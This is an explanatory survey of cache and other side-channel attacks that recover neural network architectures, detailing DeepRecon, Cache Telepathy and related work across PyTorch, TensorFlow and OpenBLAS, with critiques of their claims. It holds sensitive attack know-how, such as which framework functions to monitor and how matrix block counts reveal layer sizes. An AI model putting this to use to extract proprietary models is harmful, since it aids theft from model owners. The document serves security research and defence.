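# Model architecture extraction by side-channel attacks across deep learning frameworks

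## Neural network architecture, the software stack and side channels

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label, through a series of simpler steps called layers. An architecture and a set of weights define a trained network. The *architecture* specifies which layers the network has, their order, their sizes and how they connect. The *weights* are numbers, often millions of them, that training has adjusted to make the outputs accurate. Companies that sell access to a network often keep both secret, so customers see only the inputs and outputs.

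Running a neural network takes time, moves data through the processor's caches, draws power and gives off electromagnetic radiation. These effects all vary with what the processor is doing, so a side-channel attacker who measures one of them can sometimes work out the network's architecture. Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas (2018), in *Cache Telepathy*, described their attack as the first to do this to modern deep networks through the cache. Park, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *DNN Latency Sequencing*, recovered architectures from inside enclaves, regions of memory that the processor protects even from the operating system.

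An attacker can also extract a secret network through its ordinary interface, by sending many queries and training a substitute on the answers. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers this approach at length. A side-channel attacker may need only a single run of the network, but has to find somewhere to measure it from.

Software also sits between the network and the processor, and different users run the same network on different software. A leak may come from computation that the network requires on any software, or from the way one particular program performs that computation. The source of the leak determines how widely an attack works across different software.

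### Layers and hyperparameters

In a *fully connected* layer, every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs. A layer with 512 inputs and 10 outputs therefore holds 5,120 weights. The designer chooses the number of outputs, also called neurons, and the previous layer determines the number of inputs.

A *convolutional* layer works on images, or on stacks of image-like grids called channels. It slides a small window of weights, the filter, across the input, and at each position it multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds the products. Each filter spans all the input channels and produces one output channel. The designer chooses the number of filters, the filter's width R, the stride s (how far the filter moves between positions) and the padding p (how many rows or columns of zeros to add along each edge).

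A *pooling* layer shrinks each channel, usually by keeping the largest or the average value in each small window, and has no weights. An *activation function* changes each number separately after a fully connected or convolutional layer. ReLU, the most common one, replaces negative numbers with zero, while sigmoid and tanh map each number to a fixed range. Such choices, which fix a layer's shape, are the network's *hyperparameters*. Layers do not have to form a single line. In ResNet, a widely used family of image networks, shortcuts add the output of an earlier layer to that of a later one.

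For an input W wide, a convolution produces an output of width

floor((W − R + 2p)/s) + 1

where "floor" means rounding down. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *DeepCache*, work with a convolution that has 128 input channels of 29 × 29 values, 256 filters of 3 × 3 and output channels of 14 × 14. Those sizes fit a stride of 2 without padding: (29 − 3 + 0)/2 is 13, and adding 1 gives 14.

Attackers use the formula in reverse. Park and colleagues solve it for the stride once they have the other quantities, which here gives (29 + 0 − 3)/(14 − 1) = 2. The output size alone would not be enough. A 5 × 5 filter with a padding of 1 and the same stride also turns 29 into 14, and a 3 × 3 filter turns an input 30 wide into 14 because of the rounding. The number of multiplications can distinguish some of these cases. Each output value takes 3 × 3 × 128 = 1,152 multiplications with the 3 × 3 filter and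 3,200 with the 5 × 5 filter, so the 5 × 5 filter should take nearly three times as long.

If every weight in the example were changed, the processor would still carry out the same 58 million or so multiplications in the same order, so a trace usually reveals the architecture much more readily than the weights. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) describes one exception, a timing attack on software that skips multiplications by zero to save time, which makes its running time depend on the weights' values.

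### Why an architecture is worth stealing

Finding a good architecture can take a lot of computing time. *How to 0wn NAS in Your Spare Time* (Hong, Davinroy and colleagues, 2020) says that it took almost 40,000 GPU hours to find NASNet, a family of architectures produced by automated search. The paper's attack reconstructed another machine-designed network, ProxylessNAS-CPU, in 12 CPU hours. Comparing these figures exaggerates the attack's advantage, since the designers of ProxylessNAS reported a search of only 200 GPU hours, though that excludes the computing time used to find the architecture they started from. Someone who steals an architecture can train it on other data and for other tasks without the original weights.

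An attacker who knows a network's architecture can also use it to mount further attacks. Yan and colleagues list several that require this knowledge, including ones that recover the weights from queries and ones that determine whether a given record was in the training data. Park and colleagues reconstructed LeNet, a small image classifier, and used the copy to make slightly altered images meant to fool the original. These succeeded 57.8% of the time, compared with 34.0% for images made with the best of four well-known architectures.

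Many companies use a published architecture, so there is no secret design to steal. VGG and ResNet, the two families that Yan and colleagues attacked, are both public. In such cases the attacker learns which architecture the victim uses, which has little commercial value but is still enough for the follow-on attacks.

### One convolution on its way to the processor

The example convolution is first written as a *model definition*, a line of code or an entry in a file that specifies 128 input channels, 256 filters of 3 × 3 and a stride of 2. When the network runs, a framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow reads this definition and *dispatches* the convolution, which means that a general convolution function checks what hardware is available and picks a suitable routine. According to Hong and colleagues, most frameworks call the same function first, whether the heavy computation then runs on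 the CPU or a GPU.

The routine that the framework picks is called the *operator implementation*, and it often changes the form of the convolution. In the common method that Yan and colleagues describe, the routine copies each patch of input that the filter will cover, 1,152 numbers in our example, into one column of a new matrix. The filter has 14 × 14 = 196 positions, so this input matrix has 196 columns. The routine also lays out each of the 256 filters as a row of 1,152 weights in a filter matrix. A single multiplication of the 256 × 1,152 filter matrix by the 1,152 × 196 input matrix then computes the whole layer. The result is a 256 × 196 matrix with one row for each output channel. The layer's hyperparameters therefore determine the dimensions of the matrices.

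A *back-end library* such as OpenBLAS or Intel MKL usually performs the matrix multiplication. Its GEMM (generalized matrix multiply) routine divides the matrices into blocks that fit the processor's caches, and an attacker who counts the blocks can estimate their dimensions. A deep learning compiler such as TVM instead generates code for each layer ahead of time and packs everything into a standalone executable, so the network runs without the framework or a separate library. In both cases, the *processor* fetches instructions and data through its caches, and a cache attacker observes this activity.

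Two frameworks can differ at any level below the model definition. The table lists differences that Hong and colleagues, Park and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues found in the software they analysed.

| Software | How it executes a network |
|---|---|
| PyTorch 1.2.0 | One function handles both ordinary and depthwise convolutions; OpenBLAS multiplies the matrices |
| TensorFlow 1.14.0 | Depthwise convolutions have a function of their own; Eigen and MKL-DNN do the matrix work |
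| Darknet | Convolutions copy patches into a matrix and then call GEMM |
| TensorFlow Lite | Convolutions run as plain nested loops without GEMM, and the activation function sits inside the same routine |
| ONNX Runtime | A fully connected layer becomes two operators, a matrix multiplication and an addition |
| Executables from TVM or Glow | Each layer has its own generated loops, and the compiler may merge neighbouring operators |

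(A depthwise convolution is one in which each filter reads a single channel instead of all of them.)

Hong and colleagues ran one small network in both PyTorch and TensorFlow to see how differences between the frameworks affect an attack. In both, the attacker saw the same six operations in the same order: a convolution, a normalization step, a depthwise convolution, another normalization, an activation and an addition. PyTorch's function names did not distinguish the depthwise convolution from the ordinary one, but the timing did. From the PyTorch trace, the attacker could infer that the first convolution had 10 output channels, while the TensorFlow trace was compatible with any number up to 24. In both traces, that convolution's filters could have been either 3 or 5 wide.

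### Caches, Flush+Reload and Prime+Probe

Main memory is slow compared with a processor, so the processor keeps copies of recently used code and data in caches. It moves memory in small, fixed-size pieces called lines, and each line can go into only one group of places in the cache, called a set. The level-1 cache is small and fast and belongs to a single processor core. The last-level cache is far larger and slower, and the cores of a chip typically share it. A read finishes measurably sooner if its line is in a cache than if it has to come from main memory, and cache attacks exploit this difference.

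*Flush+Reload* works when attacker and victim share memory. Processes that use the same framework library may share one copy of it in memory, and separate virtual machines can too if the host merges identical memory pages. The attacker removes a line of the shared code from the cache, waits, then reads the line and times the read. A fast read means that the victim has used the line in the meantime. If the line is at the beginning of the convolution function, a fast read therefore indicates that the victim has started a convolution.

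*Prime+Probe* needs no shared memory. The attacker fills a cache set with their own data, waits, and reads the data back. A slow read means that another program has pushed some of it out. The attacker learns that something used the set, but not which line, and each measurement takes longer. Liu and colleagues point out that a single round can last thousands of processor cycles. Later activity in that time overwrites the signs of earlier activity. An attack on the level-1 cache suffers less from this, but the attacker must run on the same core as the victim. An attack on the last-level cache works from another core, but its measurements are slower and noisier.

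Repeating either measurement while the network runs produces a *trace*. A Flush+Reload trace resembles a list of timestamped function names. A Prime+Probe trace is a series of delays, which is harder to interpret.

Neither technique works everywhere. Intel's SGX enclaves do not allow shared memory pages, which rules out Flush+Reload. Park and colleagues add that the last-level cache in recent Intel Xeon processors no longer holds a copy of everything in the cores' private caches, which weakens both kinds of last-level cache attack.

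### What access the attacker has

The weakest attacker in this literature is a *co-located process*, an ordinary program or rented virtual machine that runs on the same physical computer as the victim and has no special privileges. Hong and colleagues assume such an attacker and cite earlier work on how to get onto the same machine as a chosen victim in a commercial cloud. They also assume that the attacker knows which framework and version the victim runs and can study it on another machine.

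A *privileged host* has much more power because it controls the operating system or the hypervisor (the program that runs the virtual machines), as a dishonest cloud provider would. It can read an unprotected network directly from memory, so it needs a side channel only when the victim runs in an enclave, whose memory the host cannot read. The host can still interrupt the enclave after nearly every instruction and record how long each one took.

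*Physical access* lets the attacker attach instruments. *CSI Neural Network* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2018) used side-channel measurements from an 8-bit AVR and a 32-bit ARM microcontroller to recover the number of layers, the number of neurons in each, the activation functions and the weights. Liu and colleagues note that such studies have dealt with small networks and that nobody knows whether the methods scale to modern ones. An attacker with the right equipment can also tap the connections between chips, which yields far cleaner data than a cache does.

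The type of signal a side-channel attack uses does not always determine the access it requires. Intel and AMD processors report their energy use to software, and an attack called DeepTheft recovers architectures from those reports without physical access to the machine.

### Measures of success

Published attacks report their success in at least four ways.

The *remaining search space* is the number of architectures that still fit the trace. Yan and colleagues cut the possibilities for a VGG network running on OpenBLAS from more than 10^35 to 16. The starting figure depends heavily on which architectures one counts as possible. Hong and colleagues give the example of MnasNet, a set of designs for an automated search. It contains about 10^13 architectures if the layers within each block have to repeat, and about 10^39 if every layer can vary freely among the same options. A researcher whose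 attack leaves a single candidate could claim either reduction on the same evidence.

*Layer-sequence accuracy* compares the recovered list of layers with the true one. If the true sequence is convolution, ReLU, pooling, convolution, ReLU, fully connected, and the attacker misses the pooling layer, a position-by-position comparison gives only the first two of six layers as correct, because every later layer has shifted by one place. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one list into the other, which is one in this example. Park and colleagues divide this distance by the length of the longer list, which would give an error rate of 17% here. They apply the measure to sequences of program functions and of smaller pieces of code.

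*Hyperparameter accuracy* is the share of filter sizes, strides and similar values that the attacker gets right. Even when the average is high, many reconstructions can contain errors. If a network has 20 hyperparameters and the attacker has an independent 97% chance of recovering each one, the attacker recovers the whole set correctly only 54% of the time.

In *identification from a known list*, the attacker determines which of several known architectures the victim is running. This is much easier than recovering an architecture without such a list, but it cannot identify a new design.

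These numbers cannot be compared directly. Narrowing 10^35 equally likely candidates to 16 gives the attacker about 112 bits of information but leaves the exact network unknown, whereas picking the right network out of 16 gives only 4 bits but identifies it. The experiments also assume different prior knowledge and use different amounts of data. Hong and colleagues use a single trace and, for the machine-designed network, assume that the attacker knows which layers it could have been built from. Park and colleagues average fifty traces for each victim and assume that the attacker knows the input image size.

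### Framework-independent and stack-specific leaks

In any of these attacks, the leak is *framework-independent* if the attacker could still get the same information when different software runs the same network. Otherwise, the leak is *stack-specific*.

A layer needs the output of the layer before it, so software has little freedom over the order of a simple chain. The network also determines the sizes of the inputs, outputs and weights, and any program that runs it has to handle data in those amounts. Individual lines of code belong to the framework. A particular line in PyTorch's convolution function does not exist in TensorFlow, so an attack that watches for it would not work on TensorFlow. The amount of arithmetic depends on both the network and the software. Methods based on the Fourier transform, or on an algorithm by Shmuel Winograd, compute the same convolution with fewer multiplications,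 so the 58 million in the example is the count for the plain method and not strictly a property of the layer.

Hong and colleagues tested their attack on PyTorch and TensorFlow and concluded that the weakness exists whichever framework the victim uses. The two frameworks are too similar for this test to establish that. Both call recognizable functions for each layer from a library that the attacker can share, and their back-end libraries both follow Goto's algorithm, a standard scheme for dividing matrices into blocks. Liu and colleagues later studied compiled executables, which have no shared library. They judged that none of the earlier cache attacks would work, but they still recovered architectures from memory patterns that the compiler's optimizations had introduced.

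The same leak can also appear in different frameworks even when the attacker has to adapt the tools to each one. Park and colleagues recovered the exact number of layers in every test network on Darknet, TensorFlow Lite and ONNX Runtime, but they had to analyse each program separately and train a new classifier for it. They sorted instructions into 33 groups of functions for Darknet, 68 for TensorFlow Lite and 216 for ONNX Runtime.

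## Reading layer types from shared framework code (2018–2020)

TensorFlow calls a different function for each type of layer, such as convolution or pooling. An attacker who applies Flush+Reload to the shared copy of those functions gets a list of the network's layers in order. Hong, Davinroy and colleagues used this in their DeepRecon attack, described in *Security Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). In 2020 the same group added timing measurements and used them to reconstruct designs the attacker had not seen before.

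### How DeepRecon works

The attacker first studies the framework's public source code and notes which function carries out which kind of layer. Hong and colleagues did this for TensorFlow 1.9 and chose ten functions to watch. Eight of them correspond to attributes of the architecture:

- convolutions
- fully connected layers
- softmaxes (the step that turns a network's final scores into probabilities)
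- ReLUs
- max-pooling layers
- average-pooling layers
- merges, where two branches of the network join
- biases, which are learned constants that a layer adds to its outputs

TensorFlow calls each of these functions once for every such element in the network. Another function runs once per query, which lets the attacker separate one query from the next. The last function runs only during training and reveals how many layers the owner is still adjusting.

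The attack needs only an ordinary process on the victim's machine. The process applies Flush+Reload to the ten functions and records the hits, without ever querying the neural network. Hong and colleagues give the example of an antivirus program that uses a neural network to spot malware. An attacker who submitted many test files to the program might raise suspicion, but a browser extension that watches the cache would not.

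The trace shows the type and order of the layers but not their sizes, because a call to the convolution function looks the same whether the filters are 3 × 3 or 5 × 5. Hong and colleagues say that they could also have extracted sizes by watching the underlying matrix library, but that this works only when the CPU does the multiplication. Using a tool that records which lines of a program run, they also found that neither the input nor the weights affected how the matrix multiplications ran. DeepRecon therefore needs only one run to get the list of layers, and observing more runs would not reveal the weights.

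### Results on 13 networks

The test covered 13 public image networks on a single Intel processor. The table gives the true number of convolutions, ReLUs and merges in six of them, followed by DeepRecon's average count over ten runs.

| Network | Convolutions (true / counted) | ReLUs (true / counted) | Merges (true / counted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 13 / 13.0 | 15 / 15.0 | 0 / 0 |
| VGG19 | 16 / 16.2 | 18 / 18 | 0 / 0.6 |
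| ResNet50 | 53 / 54.7 | 49 / 48.9 | 16 / 15.9 |
| ResNet101 | 101 / 106.9 | 97 / 96.9 | 32 / 98.7 |
| DenseNet121 | 120 / 125.4 | 121 / 119.7 | 58 / 59.3 |
| InceptionV3 | 94 / 86.9 | 76 / 62.9 | 15 / 14.7 |

Hong and colleagues measure the error by adding up the deviations for all eight attributes. The published counts give an error of 1.1 for VGG19, which has 62 of the counted elements, and 2.3 for ResNet50, which has 172. In the text, they report 2.6 and 3.1 and do not explain the difference. The higher figures may be averages of each run's error. When the counts are averaged first, an extra call in one run can cancel a missed call in another, so the lower figures can understate the error in a single run.

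The results for some larger networks are much worse. DeepRecon counted about three times as many merges as there are in ResNet101 and ResNet152, and it missed about one in six of InceptionV3's ReLUs. Hong and colleagues attribute the errors in their experiments to chance. Another program may push a line out of the cache before the attacker checks it, or the victim may call a function just as the attacker is reloading it. They compared ten runs and found no pattern. But chance does not explain why DeepRecon's count for ResNet101 averaged 98.7 merges both in ten separate runs and in ten consecutive ones.

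More likely, other steps also use the function that DeepRecon monitors to detect merges, which is part of TensorFlow's general code for element-by-element arithmetic. The ResNet50 in the test has 50 biases and the ResNet101 only one, so the two probably came from different implementations that call this code differently. If so, what a "merge" in the trace represents depends on how the network was implemented as well as on the framework.

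### Recognizing a known design

According to the paper's abstract, DeepRecon reconstructed VGG19 and ResNet50 from one forward pass (one run of the network on one input). However, the paper gives layer-by-layer reconstructions only for VGG16 and ResNet50, and just the counts for VGG19.

The VGG16 trace contained no errors. It showed five groups of convolutions (2, 2, 3, 3 and 3), with a pooling layer after each group, and then three fully connected layers. Two of the published VGG designs, C and D, have this sequence. They differ in the size of some filters, which DeepRecon cannot detect, so the attacker cannot tell which of the two is running.

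The ResNet50 trace had a few mistakes, and the attacker needs to know how a ResNet is built to repair them. Each block contains three or four convolutions and ends in a merge. The trace shows twelve blocks with three convolutions and four blocks with four, which together with the opening convolution account for all 53 convolutions. A stray or missing layer does little harm, because only one standard ResNet fits this pattern. The attacker couldn't correct mistakes this way for a new design, and Hong and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that DeepRecon works only if the attacker knows the network's family.

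The counts alone are enough to choose among known networks. Hong and colleagues recorded each of the 13 networks 50 times and trained decision trees, classifiers that apply a series of yes-or-no tests, to identify the network from its eight counts. The best tree made no mistakes, and the average accuracy was 90% for the exact network and 99% for its family. Systematic errors like those on ResNet101 do not matter here, since a network that always shows about 99 merges is as easy to recognize as one that always shows 32.

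Companies often use transfer learning, retraining only the last few layers of a public, already trained network. An attacker who recognizes the original network can download it with its weights. An attacker who watched the training can also tell from the gradient function how many layers the company retrained.

### The claim that the method carries over

Hong and colleagues believed in 2018 that their method, DeepRecon, would apply to most, if not all, popular frameworks. They argued that any large framework has to separate its code into three levels: a programming interface at the top, a library of functions for individual operators in the middle, and hardware-specific code at the bottom. DeepRecon monitors the middle level, so they expected it to work whichever interface the victim uses and whether the computation runs on one CPU or a cluster of GPUs.

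They had little evidence for this beyond TensorFlow. They report finding "some corresponding functions" in PyTorch/Caffe2 (Caffe2 was a separate framework that its developers were merging into PyTorch), but do not list these functions and did not run the attack on PyTorch/Caffe2. Their experiments did not include a GPU either.

The argument is partly right, because convolution and pooling are different calculations, and a framework that offers both will usually have separate code for each. But developers choose how to divide that code into functions. PyTorch's single convolution function hides the depthwise layers that TensorFlow's two functions reveal, and TensorFlow Lite has no separate ReLU call to count. The general idea still applies to PyTorch and TensorFlow Lite, but DeepRecon's list of eight attributes doesn't fit either one.

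### From a list of operations to a network

A list of operations does not fully describe a network with branches. When an addition appears in the trace, the attacker knows that it combined two earlier results but not which two. Hong and colleagues studied this problem in 2020 in their attack on machine-designed networks. For a toy network with six operations and one shortcut, they count 10 possible ways to connect the layers, even before considering layer sizes.

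The attacker needs to be on the victim's machine only while recording one run. Before the recording, the attacker works out which functions to watch. Afterwards, the attacker cleans up the trace by merging repeated hits from the same call, which a long-running function can produce. The time between the start of one operation and the start of the next then gives a rough duration for each. The attacker also times many layers of different shapes on a similar machine to build a lookup table from durations to possible shapes.

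The reconstruction has two stages. In the first, a program works backwards from the last operation to generate every connection pattern that the trace allows. An operation with one input, such as a ReLU, attaches to whatever came before it. For an operation with two inputs, such as an addition, the program splits the earlier part of the trace into two branches at every possible point and repeats the process on each branch. Each resulting pattern is a *candidate computation graph*.

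In the second stage, the program starts from the known input size, uses the lookup table to find plausible shapes for each layer, and computes the size of each output in turn. It discards any candidate whose sizes do not fit. Hong and colleagues list the rules for this check in a blog post on the attack. For example, an addition needs two inputs of the same size, and a ReLU leaves the size unchanged. The example convolution from earlier turns a 29 × 29 grid into a 14 × 14 one. The program therefore rejects a candidate with a shortcut around that convolution alone, because it would have to add a 29 × 29 grid to a 14 × 14 one.

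These rules follow from the mathematics of the network, so they apply in any framework, but the lookup table is valid only for the software and processor on which the attacker measured it.

### MalConv

The first victim model was MalConv, a malware detector that reads the raw bytes of a program, up to two million at a time. Its designers found the arrangement of its first layers by hand after many failed attempts, which makes the arrangement worth stealing. The network turns each byte into eight numbers, cuts the result into two slices and runs a separate convolution on each. It passes one output through a sigmoid, multiplies the result by the other output, and applies pooling and two fully connected layers.

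The trace contained 13 operations. The multiplication near the middle shows where two branches meet but not where they split, which left 20 candidate graphs. The two convolutions took nearly the same time, about 8.5 million units each, as expected from two branches of the same shape.

To estimate the sizes, Hong and colleagues timed convolutions with eight possible input channel counts, eight output channel counts, ten filter widths and nine strides, for up to 5,760 combinations. They then looked for a candidate graph that turns MalConv's input into a single number, the verdict on the file. Only one remained, and all its connections and hyperparameters were correct.

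The attacker can find only what is in the table. The table for MalConv has no convolutions with 64 channels, although 64 is a very common choice, so an attacker facing an unknown network would need a longer one. This would make it more likely that two shapes take the same time. The procedure also assumes that a pooling window is as wide as the stride of the convolution before it. This is false for VGG, whose convolutions have a stride of 1 and whose pooling windows are 2 wide.

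### ProxylessNAS-CPU

The second victim, ProxylessNAS-CPU, is much deeper and has many shortcuts, so generating every connection pattern from single operations would take too long. The attack instead uses knowledge of the search space, the set of components that the automated search could choose from. The search builds such networks from small blocks, which here have at most nine operations each.

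The program slides windows of one to nine operations along the trace and counts how often each sequence appears. It then applies some rules of the search space, such as requiring a normalization step after every convolution, and keeps the most frequent sequence of each length. One eight-operation block, which appeared 15 times, has an ordinary convolution, then a depthwise convolution, then another ordinary convolution, with normalization after each and an activation after the first two. Building candidates from blocks instead of single operations left 180,224 candidates.

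Because durations alone did not settle the sizes, the attacker also counted calls to the matrix multiplication routine and to a routine that copies parts of the matrices. In one block, the depthwise convolution caused 143 multiplications. PyTorch performs roughly one per channel, and channel counts are usually even, so the attacker considered 142 and 144. The attacker then tested the remaining possibilities for the preceding convolution in 60 runs on another machine, and estimated that it had 24 input and 144 output channels. After the program had analyzed the whole network this way, one candidate remained, again without errors.

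*Ownership Verification of DNN Architectures via Hardware Cache Side Channels* (Lou, Guo and colleagues, 2021), which aimed to use cache traces to prove that a competitor had copied an architecture, called both of the group's attacks "very coarse-grained". It said they detect convolutions but not their type or hyperparameters. That is true of DeepRecon but too harsh on the 2020 attack, which recovered both, although for the larger network it also relied on the matrix library and a known search space. A fairer criticism is that two successes are too few to show how often the method would leave several candidates or none.

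### Which framework the results come from

Hong and colleagues say they implemented the attack in both PyTorch and TensorFlow, but they report one result for each victim and do not break the results down by framework.

| Victim | PyTorch 1.2.0 | TensorFlow 1.14.0 |
|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 20 candidates reduced to 1, no errors (framework inferred from the trace) | No separate result |
| ProxylessNAS-CPU | 180,224 candidates reduced to 1, no errors (framework inferred from the trace) | No separate result |

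The published details suggest that the reconstructions of MalConv and ProxylessNAS-CPU were both done in PyTorch. The list of functions to watch covers 13 kinds of operation in PyTorch and seven in TensorFlow. The TensorFlow list lacks one-dimensional convolution, sigmoid, multiplication and max pooling, all of which MalConv needs. It covers every operation in ProxylessNAS-CPU, so an attack on that network in TensorFlow may well be possible. But the paper's trace of that network counts calls to a copying routine listed only under OpenBLAS, the library that PyTorch used in the experiments. The paper's only TensorFlow trace is of the toy network, which does not establish that the full reconstruction works in TensorFlow.

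### Timings and function maps have to be redone

The toy traces also show that timings transfer poorly between frameworks. According to the paper's description, the first convolution needs 27 multiplications for each output value and the depthwise convolution needs one. In TensorFlow, the first convolution took about 25 times as long as the depthwise one. In PyTorch, the depthwise convolution took longer, at 3.7 million processor cycles against 2 million. PyTorch carried it out as ten small matrix multiplications, one for each channel, and the overhead of starting them probably outweighed the arithmetic.

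Hong and colleagues describe computation time as proportional to the number of multiplications. These traces suggest that this proportionality can fail across different kinds of convolution, even within one framework. Their attack can handle this because it compares each duration with measurements of the same operation, but an attacker who applied PyTorch measurements to TensorFlow would draw the wrong conclusions.

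They also argue that an attacker who measures new timings can extend the attack to GPUs. The attacker should still be able to recover the list of operations, because the framework calls the same functions before the GPU does any work. The timings are less certain. A framework usually hands a job to the GPU and continues without waiting for it to finish, so the gap between two calls may depend only weakly on the size of the computation.

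The list of functions to watch is also tied to one framework and usually to one version of it. The group made lists for TensorFlow 1.9 in 2018 and TensorFlow 1.14 in 2020. In 2020 they watched the same source files as before for fully connected layers, average pooling and additions, but different lines. They watched different files for convolutions and ReLUs, perhaps by choice. Hong and colleagues consider it realistic for the attacker to have the same version as the victim, because cloud providers steer customers towards a few standard packages. But a victim who compiles the same source with different settings can still move the code.

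### The need for shared memory

Both attacks require the attacker and victim to share the framework's code in memory. In the DeepRecon experiments, both processes ran on one operating system and used the same installed copy of TensorFlow, so they shared its code automatically. In the 2020 experiments, the victim ran in a virtual machine, where sharing depends on the host merging memory pages. Yan and colleagues described page merging in 2018 as widely deployed in public clouds, but a provider can block this attack by turning it off.

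Sharing also hinders the attacker, because a cache hit shows that some program called the function but not which one. If two users run networks at the same time, their layers are mixed in one trace. Hong and colleagues based one of their proposed defences on this. They still chose Flush+Reload for DeepRecon because its traces contain less noise than those from Prime+Probe.

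## Reading matrix sizes from the linear algebra library (2018–2020)

DeepRecon recovers a list of layers without their sizes. An attacker can infer most of the sizes from the number of steps the underlying linear algebra library takes to multiply matrices, because larger layers need larger matrices, which take more steps. Yan and colleagues used this in Cache Telepathy, published as a preprint in 2018 and in a peer-reviewed version in 2020.

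Cache Telepathy can use either Flush+Reload or Prime+Probe. In the 2020 version, Yan and colleagues wrote that most cloud providers disable page merging for security, so the results for Prime+Probe matter more in practice.

### From a layer to a matrix multiplication

The first convolution in VGG's second group has 64 input channels, 128 filters of 3 × 3 and output channels of 112 × 112. Each patch of the input contains 64 × 3 × 3 = 576 numbers, and there is one patch for each of the 112 × 112 = 12,544 output positions. The library therefore multiplies a 128 × 576 filter matrix by a 576 × 12,544 input matrix.

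An attacker who learns these dimensions can work backwards. The filter matrix has 128 rows, so the layer has 128 filters. The previous layer had 64 output channels, so the filter width is

√(576/64) = 3

If the previous layer's output was also 112 × 112, the convolution must have a padding of 1, because without padding a 3 × 3 filter would shrink the grid to 110 × 110. For the first layer, the attacker uses the number of channels in the input image, which is public.

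Both versions of the paper omit the final + 1 from the standard formula for the number of columns. Their formula therefore gives 111 × 111 = 12,321 columns for this layer instead of 12,544, even when the padding on both edges is included.

A fully connected layer is simpler because its weights already form a matrix, with one row for each input and one column for each output. The dimensions of that matrix are the numbers of neurons. If the owner runs a batch of eight images, each convolution causes eight identical multiplications in a row, while a fully connected layer handles all eight images in one multiplication. The attacker can count the repetitions to find the batch size, then divide the number of convolution multiplications by it to get the number of convolutions.

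The matrix dimensions do not fully determine the architecture. If one layer has 12,544 output positions and the next has 3,136, either a pooling layer or a stride of 2 could have halved the grid's width and height. A 2 × 4 filter gives the same matrix dimensions as a 1 × 8 filter, so Yan and colleagues assume that filters are square, as nearly all modern ones are. The dimensions also do not show which activation function a layer uses, but the attacker can distinguish ReLU from sigmoid and tanh by checking whether the network uses the system's standard mathematics library, which ReLU does not need.

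### How OpenBLAS divides the work

Yan and colleagues use m for the number of output positions, k for the dimension that the two matrices share and n for the number of filters. In the example, m is 12,544, k is 576 and n is 128. OpenBLAS cuts each dimension into blocks of a fixed size. On the test machine, the block sizes for double-precision matrices were 512 for m, 256 for k and 16,384 for n.

The block sizes only loosely match the cache sizes here. A block of 512 × 256 eight-byte numbers takes up 1 MB, four times the size of the test machine's level-2 cache. This does not affect the attack, because the attacker only needs to know the block sizes, which are in OpenBLAS's public source code.

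The 128 filters fit within a single block of n. The library then takes one slice of k at a time, and for each slice it does the following:

1. It copies the first block of input patches into a buffer.
2. It copies the filters into another buffer in pieces of 24 filters, and multiplies after each piece.
3. It copies each of the remaining blocks of patches in turn, and multiplies after each one.

The copying puts the numbers next to each other in memory, which makes the multiplication faster. OpenBLAS uses one routine to copy patches and another to copy filters, and a cache attack can reveal which is running.

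For the example, 576/256 is 2.25, so there are three slices. In each slice, the attacker sees one copy of patches, then six copies of filters (128/24 is 5.3, rounded up), and then 24 more copies of patches, which makes 25 blocks of patches in total (12,544/512 is 24.5, rounded up). A trace that Yan and colleagues published has the same form, with one copy of patches, 11 copies of filters and two more copies of patches. That multiplication therefore had three blocks of patches and 11 pieces of filters.

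### From block counts to exact dimensions

With 25 blocks, m could be anywhere from 12,289 to 12,800. The attacker can narrow this range because OpenBLAS divides the last full block and the remainder evenly between the final two blocks, rather than leaving a small block at the end. In the example, the library processes 23 blocks of 512 patches and then two blocks of 384.

Yan and colleagues assume that the time for a block is proportional to its size, so a block of 384 should take three quarters as long as a full one. With b for the number of blocks, P for the full block size, and t for the measured durations, the estimate is

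m = (b − 2) × P + 2 × (t_last / t_full) × P

which gives 23 × 512 + 2 × 0.75 × 512 = 12,544. The same method works for k. The three slices have sizes 256, 160 and 160, and the last takes 62.5% as long as the full one, so the estimate is 256 + 2 × 0.625 × 256 = 576.

These estimates do not have to be exact. With 64 input channels and a square filter, k can only be 64, 256, 576, 1,024 and so on, so an attacker who measured 550 would still choose 576.

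The attacker can find the number of filters without timing. Six pieces of 24 mean there are between 121 and 144 filters. Yan and colleagues assume the number is a multiple of 64, which leaves 128.

The timing step fails if m or k is no more than twice its block size, because then there is no full block to compare with the last one. For example, one layer in the second of ResNet-50's four kinds of module has 28 × 28 = 784 output positions, but the attack could only place this number between 524 and 1,536. It found ranges instead of exact values for most layers in the second and third modules, though it recovered the number of filters with negligible error throughout.

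The number format affects these limits too. The upper end of that range, 1,536, is three times the published block size of 512, but the expected limit is twice the block size. The upper end of a published range for k is 384, which is not a multiple of 256. Block sizes of 768 and 384 would explain both values. OpenBLAS uses different block sizes for single precision, so the networks probably ran in that format. With slices of 384, the value of 576 in the example would fall below the limit, and the attacker would get a range for it.

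### Narrowing the ranges

Many of these ranges contain only one value that fits the rest of the network. The attack estimated that the last layer of ResNet's first module had about 3,072 output positions (the true number is 56 × 56 = 3,136) and that the first layer of the second module had between 524 and 1,536. Pooling or striding divides the number of positions by roughly a square number. Dividing 3,072 by 4 gives 768, which is in the range, but dividing it by 9 gives 341, which is too low. The grid must therefore have shrunk by a factor of 2 in each direction, which is correct even though the estimate of 768 is slightly off.

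Yan and colleagues find filter widths in the same way. For the third layer in the second module, they placed k between 68 and 384 and estimated that the previous layer had 118 filters. A width of 1 would make k 118, and a width of 2 would make it 472, which is too large, so the width is 1. Another value for k fits if the layer takes its input from the first module instead, so the attacker has to keep both possibilities.

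To find shortcuts, the attacker looks at the time between multiplications. Adding two outputs takes extra time, so a longer gap than the neighbouring layers' sizes would explain suggests an addition. The attacker then looks for an earlier layer whose output has the same dimensions. ResNet's first module had only one such layer, and the reconstructed connections were all correct. In the third and fourth modules, the matrices were so small that the extra time did not stand out.

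The gaps between multiplications depend on the framework, unlike the rules about sizes. During each gap, the processor normalizes the last output and prepares the next input, and the time this takes can vary between frameworks.

### OpenBLAS compared with Intel MKL

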